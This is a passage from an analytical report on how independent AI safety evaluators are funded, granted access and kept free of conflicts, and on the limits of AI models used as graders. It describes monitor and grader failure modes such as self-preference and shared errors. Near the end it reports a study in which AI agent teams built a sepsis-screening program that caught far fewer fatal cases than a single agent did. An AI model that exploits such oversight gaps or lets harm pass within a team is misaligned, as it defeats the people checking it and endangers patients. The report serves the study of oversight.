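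Companies can also influence the text of a report. METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Nothing suggests that any edits were improper, but even without a fee, METR did not have sole control over the wording.

To address the problem of repeat business in auditing, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore recommended in a 2002 article that auditors be appointed for a fixed term. The client could not dismiss them during the term or rehire them after it, which makes $q_m$ and $q_h$ equal. This would have a serious drawback for AI, because an evaluator who has just learned how a company's systems work would have to leave, and there are few others to take over.

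### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum published its AEF-1 standard in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Section 2.2 of the standard bars the company that provides the system from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and a checklist covers particular kinds, such as equity stakes and staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

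Bak-Coleman objects that the employment question misses pending job offers, past consulting and recent departures. Most conflict-of-interest policies look back over several years. The journal *PNAS*, for example, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before submission.

- One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in October was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
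- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the documentation for GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

In the first example, "No" was the correct answer, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR told readers more than the checklist asked for. The other two examples also show that evaluators can complete the checklist truthfully and still leave out something readers would want to know. None of the three shows that a tie changed a finding, which limits what they prove about the evaluators. The checklist is still flawed, because outsiders usually cannot tell whether a tie had an effect, and conflict-of-interest rules exist for that reason.

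He also criticizes Section 2.2 for barring control by the company under assessment but not by its rivals, so Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI without breaking the rule. His example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. He acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. American heart associations go further when they write treatment guidelines, and bar panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer from voting on the affected recommendations.

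The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 partly closes this gap. It says that frontier companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators. On a natural reading, this includes rivals of the company being evaluated, though a minority investment might not count as ownership. The letter also rules out other significant commercial business with frontier companies and any reward that depends on the findings. These conditions could soon matter because Anthropic, according to Kalkar and colleagues, has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice. If that practice assessed Anthropic's own models, it would be hard to reconcile with the letter.

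Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That timing reduces the concern about a conflict of interest only if nobody had discussed the appointment earlier.

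Section 2.4 imposes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, which arguably covers job talks, old consulting contracts and spouses even if the checklist omits them. Under METR's policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff decide what counts as a potential conflict by asking whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading the full details. The test is sensible, but if the theory of moral seduction is right, staff with a conflict are poorly placed to apply it.

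The same problem affects whoever writes the rules. In research described by Carnegie Mellon University, professionals judged conflict-of-interest policies less fairly when the policies applied to their own field. Loewenstein, a co-author of the research, concluded that doctors and financial advisers should help draft such policies, but noted that they had generally made their own rules. Evaluators also wrote AEF-1 themselves, and according to Bak-Coleman almost all of its 39 references are about AI, although medicine has studied conflicts of interest for decades. Letting outsiders with experience in studying such conflicts revise the conflict rules would take little effort.

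Their strongest defence is again that expertise is scarce in such a small field, as AI companies and safety officials told Curi. The formula for mean squared error shows when this matters. An experienced evaluator whose method underestimates a failure rate by 1, and whose loyalties lower the estimate by another 1, has a squared bias of 4. A newcomer with no ties whose estimate is off by 4 has a squared bias of 16. Replacing the first with the second would make the verdict worse. This argument supports letting former employees do evaluations if they disclose their ties, but it doesn't justify letting the developer choose and pay them.

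### Separating the payer from the evaluator

Several proposals would use the same experts but change who hires them. In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie suggested that frontier companies each pay about 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. This was then roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which they considered comparable to the audit fees of large American firms. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate those who had worked with one company for a set period.

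In their version, an industry body would start the fund and companies would join voluntarily. No single company could then punish an assessor by withholding a fee. But a company that disliked the results could leave, and the fund would have a reason to keep its largest contributors happy. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose making payment compulsory by law. A fund administrator would collect the fees and assign the work through a committee with fixed terms. Neither companies nor evaluators would have a role in the administrator's governance. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

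Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing arrangements, which separate the payer from the reviewer to different degrees.

| Arrangement | Who pays | How far it separates payer and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| US board that oversees company auditors | Public companies and brokers, by law | The board is separate, but companies still hire their own auditors |
| UK "skilled person" reviews of financial firms | The firm under review | The regulator can appoint the reviewer, but sometimes the firm does |
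| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | Trustees protect members from dismissal, but the board needs further money from Meta |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | Separate committees choose and review the research |

None of these is a close precedent for a fund that assigns and pays the auditor of a particular company. Gujarat's experiment is closer, and the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues corresponds to it fairly well. Their committee replaces Gujarat's random assignment, their pooled fund replaces its central pool, and their protected reserve for replication and retesting could pay for back-checks. They would pay evaluators for reaching agreed milestones, but not pay more for finding more failures, since that would create the opposite bias. Gujarat's bonus for accuracy has no real equivalent in the proposal,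 because it requires someone to know the right answer.

A committee also brings back some of the discretion that a random draw removes. Evaluators would now have the committee to please, and if its members favoured one method, applicants would learn to offer it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest rotation or competitive selection among qualified bidders. Drawing lots among those bidders would be simpler, and nobody could influence the draw.

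The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a clearinghouse provide both accreditation and funding. It argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. That is slightly overstated, because government institutes also do some of this work, but it describes most outside testing. Combining accreditation with funding is efficient, but it would give one body great power over which evaluators survive. Kalkar and colleagues separate the two decisions. Their fund administrator sits under the body that designates evaluators but is governed separately.

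Pooled funding would not remove every conflict. Evaluators could still hope for a job at the company they evaluate, so they would need to wait for a set period before accepting one. They could also still fear losing future access unless the law required developers to admit whomever the fund sent. Pooled funding would also have to withstand industry lobbying. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues combine moral seduction with what they call issue-cycle theory to explain why conflicts of interest are so pervasive in auditing. In this theory, public attention peaks after a scandal and then fades, while the industry's interest in the rules stays constant. After Enron, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

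## Independence and what it secures

Independence means that an evaluator has no ties to the developer that could influence the verdict. Money is only one such tie. An evaluator paid by a public fund might still use the developer's test software, follow the developer's schedule, or have learned to do evaluations while working for the developer.

### The parts of independence

IEEE 1012, the standard behind Haugen's rule for who counts as a verification organisation, divides independence into three parts. Verifiers have technical independence if they form their own understanding of the problem, use their own tools where they can, and did not work on the system. They have managerial independence if they decide what to test, how and when, and can report their results without the developer's approval. They have financial independence if the developer does not control their budget, and so can't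 end an awkward investigation by cutting the funds.

A verifier can have one kind of independence without the others. A financially independent evaluator that runs the developer's test suite will repeat any mistakes in it. Boeing's authorised representatives understood the aircraft well but had little managerial or financial independence.

Haugen adds that cultural, educational and ethical ties can also compromise independence. The shared mistakes in Knight and Leveson's 27 student programs illustrate the educational kind. These ties are the hardest to remove, because a verifier who shares no training with AI developers probably can't understand what they built. Haugen also counts knowledge of the field as a support for objectivity, so two of his recommendations partly conflict.

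IEEE 1012 also grades ways of organising verification. In the lowest grade, called "embedded" verification, the developer's own staff check the work alongside the people doing it, with minimal independence of all three kinds. AI companies use "embedded" for outsiders who work inside the company, which is a clear improvement on using the developer's own staff. But outsiders who work with the developers every day may also come to see the system as the developers do.

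### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Independence in fact, which is close to impartiality, means that nothing improper influences the judgement. Independence in appearance means that an informed outsider would see no reason to suspect improper influence. Courts have thought about independence in appearance for much longer than AI evaluators have.

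Higgins and Levy, in *Judicial Policy, Public Perception, and the Science of Decision Making*, describe three grounds on which English law can disqualify a judge. Actual bias is very hard to prove, since often only the judge could know about it, and an unconsciously biased judge doesn't know either. The law therefore presumes bias when a judge has a direct interest in the case, such as money at stake or membership of an organisation that is a party to it. In other cases, courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, a test the House of Lords settled in *Porter v Magill* (2001).

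Appearance serves here as a proxy for fact, so judging by it will exclude some impartial verifiers and admit some partial ones. Suppose that 30 of 100 available verifiers are partial, and that 24 of those 30 have visible ties to the developer, as do 14 of the 70 impartial ones. Excluding everyone with ties leaves 62 verifiers, of whom 6 are partial. The share of partial verifiers falls from 30 per cent to about 10 per cent, but 14 impartial verifiers are lost. A profession with thousands of members can easily absorb that loss, but AI evaluation may not be able to.

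Higgins and Levy doubt that the courts apply the test well. Judges decide what the imaginary observer knows and thinks, and they often assume this observer has technical legal knowledge and great patience. Sometimes they do this when their own impartiality is in question. While leading an Australian inquiry into trade unions, Dyson Heydon accepted an invitation to speak at a fundraising event for the main political rival of the unions' party. He withdrew from the event after public criticism but refused to leave the inquiry. In his 66 pages of reasons, he never considered that an observer might see things differently. American judges have had trouble with a similar test. When the US Supreme Court considered a judge whose election campaign had received $3 million from one side in a pending case, the Chief Justice dissented and listed 40 questions that the majority's test left open.

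Higgins and Levy would replace much of this with a code based on legal policy, research on how people decide, and surveys of public opinion. Their proposal would suit AI evaluation, where METR's staff also have to imagine a reasonable outsider when deciding which of their own ties to disclose. Someone could instead describe the ties to a few hundred people and ask what they think.

METR would probably do badly in such a survey. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to withdraw. This is a fair complaint about whether METR appears independent, but weaker evidence about whether it is. METR was willing to say that Anthropic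 had plausibly crossed its own threshold, which is some evidence that METR is independent in practice.

### An outsider with a fixed opinion and an insider who objects

Independent verifiers can still give partial verdicts, because ties to a company are not the only source of bias. A critic who has never worked for, taken money from or met anyone at an AI company might be convinced that one particular company is reckless. If the critic fails that company's model but would have passed a rival's model on the same evidence, the verdict is partial.

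A critic who thinks that *every* frontier model is dangerous would fail the file under any name, and so passes the swap test, just as the coin-tosser does. But the verdict is worthless because it did not depend on the evidence.

A verifier can hold a strong opinion and still respond properly to evidence. Suppose a verifier starts at odds of 100 to 1 that a model is unsafe, and then sees results that are 20 times as likely from a safe model. The odds should fall to 5 to 1, so the verifier still refuses the model even after giving the results their full weight. Some judges have tried to define bias as having a "closed mind", meaning an opinion that evidence can't change. Higgins and Levy reject this definition because courts would find it too difficult to apply. It may be easier to apply in safety verification, where someone can ask the verifier before testing begins which results would lead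 to a pass, and a verifier who can't name any has a closed mind.

Independence isn't necessary for impartiality either. Roger Boisjoly depended on Morton Thiokol for a salary and still argued against the launch that its largest customer wanted. OpenAI's own staff found the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release.

Boisjoly's verdict had no protection, because his managers could overrule him and did. Insiders who object can also lose their jobs, and colleagues who see this happen may keep their own objections to themselves. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's recent firings of safety researchers expose the danger of relying on companies to check themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is not neutral, but the risk to employees who object doesn't depend on why OpenAI dismissed anyone. Managerial and financial independence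 would have made it much harder for the company to change Boisjoly's "no" to a "yes" before passing it on, though it would not have made him any fairer.

### Access against distance

A verifier outside the company is safe from most of this but may not be able to verify much. Without access to the training process or internal records, an outsider can test the public product but otherwise has to rely on what the company says. The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ largely in how much an auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

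*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to a model, information about it, and time to study it. Evaluators with "black-box" access can question a model and read its answers. With "white-box" access they can also examine its internal workings and retrain it. Access, information and time depend on each other, since white-box access is of limited use to a team with four days to use it. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

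According to Charnock and colleagues, more access should reduce errors in both directions, because evaluators can find hidden capabilities and rerun tests that gave a false alarm. It also lets them check things outside the model, which they can't do through a chat window. Apollo Research points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on procedures, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

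But a verifier inside the company needs the host's permission to get in, to stay and usually to publish. Let $f$ be the chance that an evaluator finds a serious flaw if there is one, and $g$ the chance that the public then learns of it. The public hears about the flaw with probability

$$f \times g.$$

An outsider who finds 20 per cent of flaws and can publish 95 per cent of those informs the public of 19 per cent of all flaws. An embedded evaluator who finds 60 per cent and can publish only half of those informs the public of 30 per cent. With these numbers, embedding is better for the public unless the host suppresses more than about two thirds of the findings. The company also hears about the flaws an embedded evaluator finds, whether or not they are published, and may fix them, which is an advantage this calculation leaves out.

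Suppose a reader thinks a serious flaw is 50 per cent likely before seeing the embedded evaluator's report. If the report mentions no flaw, the chance falls only to 41 per cent, because the evaluator may have missed the flaw or the host company may have removed it from the report. If the evaluator always says when a redaction affected its conclusions, a report that mentions neither a flaw nor such a redaction lowers the chance to 29 per cent. The right to disclose redactions is therefore useful even when the evidence stays secret. A notice of redaction by itself is harder to interpret, because the company may have removed an ordinary trade secret.

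Access also creates problems for the company. Charnock and colleagues list leaks, the staff time needed to supervise visitors, and the risk that evaluators who work with several developers will carry know-how from one to another. They think safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and logs of which files a visitor opened, can deal with most of these problems. These precautions are reasonable, but a log of opened files also shows the company what the evaluator suspects.

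### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies began admitting evaluators on new terms in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave METR's team equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes.

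OpenAI's agreements are narrower and vary by assessor. The table draws on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors' announcements and Mowshowitz, who quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator and host | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
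| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Results on released models only, with possible redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Lessons as the work proceeds; the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

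METR accepts no money from frontier AI companies, and Transluce is working for OpenAI without a fee, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results.

Transluce takes no fee but still lacks managerial independence, because OpenAI must approve its individual staff, chooses which evaluations they may review, and decides whether to grant requests for more. METR has more freedom at OpenAI because it can set its own priorities, but only within the training run that OpenAI agreed to open. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That work may be very useful, but a team that helps debug a training run will later have a stake in believing the run went well.

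OpenAI's new terms still improve considerably on its old ones. In November 2025, OpenAI reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications before release. Under the contract excerpts it published at the time, anything an assessor produced with an unreleased model was confidential, and so were the terms of the agreement itself. A year later, Apollo and Transluce have both published the main terms of their agreements and are allowed to explain how redactions affect their conclusions. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. If Transluce disagrees with the company, it can take the disagreement to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings.

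The rule on conversations with employees is more troubling. Apollo may publish what it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before telling the public, though it could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The rule has a decent reason behind it, since casual remarks are often wrong, but it leaves OpenAI in control of the evidence the company is least likely to have written down.

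Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

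The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum is the closest thing to such a standard, and OpenAI's pilot falls short of it in at least two respects. The signatories want embedded evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, which Transluce says it does not have. They would allow only time-limited redactions to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, whereas Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about internal-only models. Apollo's argument about internal use applies to those models. The signatories also call for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

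Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication. This is normal practice for security flaws, where early disclosure can help attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that a company's safety argument is weak, because attackers can't use that finding to break into a server.

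Anthropic's terms were seriously tested when the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they were meant to hide. Readers who could not see the evidence had to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement if they have good reason to trust METR, so an evaluator's independence in appearance matters more when evidence is heavily redacted.

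Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can complain about a supervisor it dislikes, but it can't remove them. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is Gyges's best argument, because it would apply even if METR's staff had no friends in the industry.

### What laws and commitments require

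Very few laws yet require developers to give outside evaluators access. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, creates an official status that verification organisations must obtain by 2028, but as Kalkar and colleagues point out, it does not require any developer to use one. A companion bill would require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has launched a pilot in which the state can select up to five verification organisations.

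Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits of catastrophic risk from 2028. Developers will then no longer be able to avoid scrutiny by declining to invite auditors, but people could still disagree about who counts as independent and what auditors may see.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a pledge without the force of law. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, developers should under the accord watch for risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators check that the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board should oversee the findings and the company's response.

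Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter definitions, but OpenAI's pilot suggests the objection is right. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, even though he thinks the pilot breaks Sam Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access.

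The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply. Signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they search and cannot find any. They must give these evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues complain that the code does not specify what counts as appropriate in practice. The code allows three standards (best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes), which Charnock and colleagues match to three levels of access. On their reading, a company with a minor update to an existing model could comply by letting evaluators query the model and telling them very little about how it was made.

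## When an algorithm does the verifying

Evaluators who can only query a model can still collect thousands of its answers, far more than they have time to read, so they often use another program to grade them. An algorithmic verifier is a program, often itself an AI model, that generates or grades safety evidence. Haugen, writing about ships, argued that such a verifier can hide the human biases that independence is meant to limit, even though it may seem to remove them because it has no financial or personal ties to the developer.

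### People's choices inside the program

People decide what a verifying program looks for, which examples it learns from and where its thresholds are set. If the developer makes these choices, the program can inherit the developer's blind spots. Haugen compares such a program to toy binoculars with cheerful pictures built in, which show bright skies wherever you point them. Sometimes the bias is deliberate, as in his example of SABRE, a flight reservation system that listed American Airlines' own flights first. The airline's president testified that this advantage was the reason for building it.

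His main example is an autonomous ferry that has to tell canoes from logs because it may run over a log but never a canoe. Suppose the ferry's detector mistakes 10 in every 1,000 canoes for logs, mostly in fog, and a second program monitors the detector for these mistakes. If the monitor misses a tenth of them, one canoe in 1,000 is still in danger. But if the developer trained both programs on the same photographs, with hardly any canoes in fog, the monitor might miss nine tenths, leaving nine canoes in 1,000 in danger. The ferry would also look safer, because the monitor would raise fewer alarms.

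Programs that generate tests can also be biased. A genetic algorithm keeps the test cases that bring a system closest to a mistake and recombines them into harder ones, but someone has to tell it which cases are realistic. A limit of 11 knots might seem generous for a canoe, since it is roughly the record speed over 200 metres, but Haugen asks what happens if there is more than one person in the canoe. If the developer also built the detector to assume that anything faster than 11 knots is not a canoe, the tests would never reveal the mistake.

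A human surveyor can make bad assumptions too, but an assessor can ask about the surveyor's training and methods, which is much harder to do with a neural network. Haugen shows that a developer's program can share the developer's errors, but he didn't measure how often this happens.

### Insider and outsider verifiers

Haugen borrows the terms "emic" and "etic" from social science. An emic account describes a culture in its members' own concepts, while an etic account describes it from an outsider's viewpoint. An emic verifier therefore shares the developer's viewpoint, and an etic one does not.

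His preferred remedy is for an independent organisation to build and control the verifying program. This is difficult on a moving ship, because an outsider's monitor might interfere with the controls, and it would be unclear who was responsible if it did. The monitor may also need internal data that the manufacturer regards as secret. Classification societies could deal with this by requiring a standard connection for outside monitors as a condition of certification.

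Alternatively, the developer could build the program and outsiders could verify it. This keeps responsibility clear, but the developer then produces the primary evidence and the outsiders only assess it. The outsiders also have a second complicated system to check.

Both arrangements exist in AI. When Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to fix and analyse the tests of Opus 4.6, the verifier was about as emic (that is, as much an insider) as possible. Transluce's review of selected internal evaluations at OpenAI is closer to the second remedy. An independent evaluator can also lose some of its outsider's viewpoint without noticing if it uses a developer's model to grade that developer's products.

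### Graders that favour their own answers

Researchers have measured how far AI graders favour their own answers. A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different graders ranked the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order and without names.

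On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The largest possible difference is seven places. All eight models favoured themselves, but by very different amounts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at about 4.7. For the smaller Qwen model, the figures were about 6.7 and 7.0.

The doctors' review of the answers was incomplete, so the study can't show which model ranked them most accurately. But the eight models cannot all have placed their own answers correctly. If they had, the average places they gave themselves would add up to 36, the sum of the places from first to eighth, rather than about 27.

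The effect appeared even when the graders were not told who wrote an answer. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the average effect fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the list of grading criteria also made little difference. The models were probably responding to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it used.

Using a different model from the same company doesn't solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open models, and no model graded its own answers. A family's answers won about 55 per cent of the time when the grader came from the same family and 48 per cent when it came from another. The effect remained after controlling for human judgements of quality.

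Text from a grader's own model family was about twice as predictable to that grader, word for word, and adjusting for this reduced the measured family effect by 61 per cent. Familiarity may therefore explain much of the preference, though this is only a correlation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some self-preference remained even among the texts most predictable to the graders.

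There is also good evidence that earlier studies exaggerated the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that got a question wrong is often unsure how to grade it, and may choose its own wrong answer almost at random. They replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the grader still chose it. In one test, a small Qwen model had favoured its own inferior answers 38 per cent of the time, but only about 5 of those 38 percentage points were specific to its own answers. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

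Uncertainty could also explain the smaller Qwen model's result in the medical study, because random ranking moves a weak answer towards the middle. It can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's result, because random ranking would give Sol's answers an average rank of 4.5, and Sol gave them an average of 1.7.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models grade selections instead of written answers, to remove differences in style. Self-preference disappeared when the models didn't know whose selection they were grading. But labeling a selection as the model's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship is therefore worthwhile, although it can't hide a familiar style.

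### Different models, same mistakes

A grader from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

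The random baseline is somewhat too low, because people and models often find one wrong option more tempting than the others. An error in the answer key would also make good models appear to share a mistake. Neither possibility should reassure an evaluator much, since a tempting mistake can still mislead both the model and its grader.

A small example shows how this distorts grades. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader, relying on its own knowledge, would get 80 right. Both are wrong on 15 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those, the grader marks 9 wrong answers as right. It also marks 5 correct answers as wrong, because those are the questions that only the grader got wrong. The model's score is therefore

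$$70 - 5 + 9 = 74.$$

If they had agreed on only a third of their shared errors, the two kinds of mistake would have cancelled out and the score would have been 70. In real data, Kim and colleagues found that graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity more carefully. Two accurate models will agree often even if they have nothing in common, so the researchers built on a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

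$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors are independent. For two models that are each 90 per cent accurate, the expected share is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82 per cent. If the observed share is 91 per cent, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is.

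In one experiment, nine models graded other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. With the graded model's accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

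Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. They did not show that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar without making it less capable. The models in both studies are now old, but the trend is a reason to expect newer models' mistakes to overlap more.

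Adding more AI graders to a panel then helps very little, according to the formula for correlated judges. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that AI graders of legal reasoning agreed with one another far more than with trained human annotators. A panel of such graders could look very reliable even if they shared a bias. The make-up of the panel also matters. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, it changed 18.5 per cent of outcomes compared with a panel that represented the four families equally.

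### People who trust the grader

A person usually reads the grader's output before anyone acts on it, and automation bias can weaken this check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

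Errors of commission can be very common, even among experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

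The size of the effect depends on the task and the people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimates that US military cadets at West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the general public. Their training may have helped, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to checking an AI grader. They asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures.

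The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits but only 31 per cent of those they could notice only by understanding the reporting rules. Safety graders probably make many errors of the second kind, for example by misunderstanding what counts as deception.

Errors of omission are harder to address, because reviewers can't correct a transcript they never see. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain deception and the grader flags 80 of them. People who review only the flagged transcripts will miss the other 20, however sceptical they are. They would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

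### Responsibility in teams of agents

Developers increasingly use teams of AI agents, which could divide up a verification task as a human team would. Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team.

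In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed. The goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to spend an average of no more than $1,000 per patient, but the program could not meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the average cost would be at least $1,445. The researchers compared the choices of a single agent with those of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

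With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest, at 3 points.

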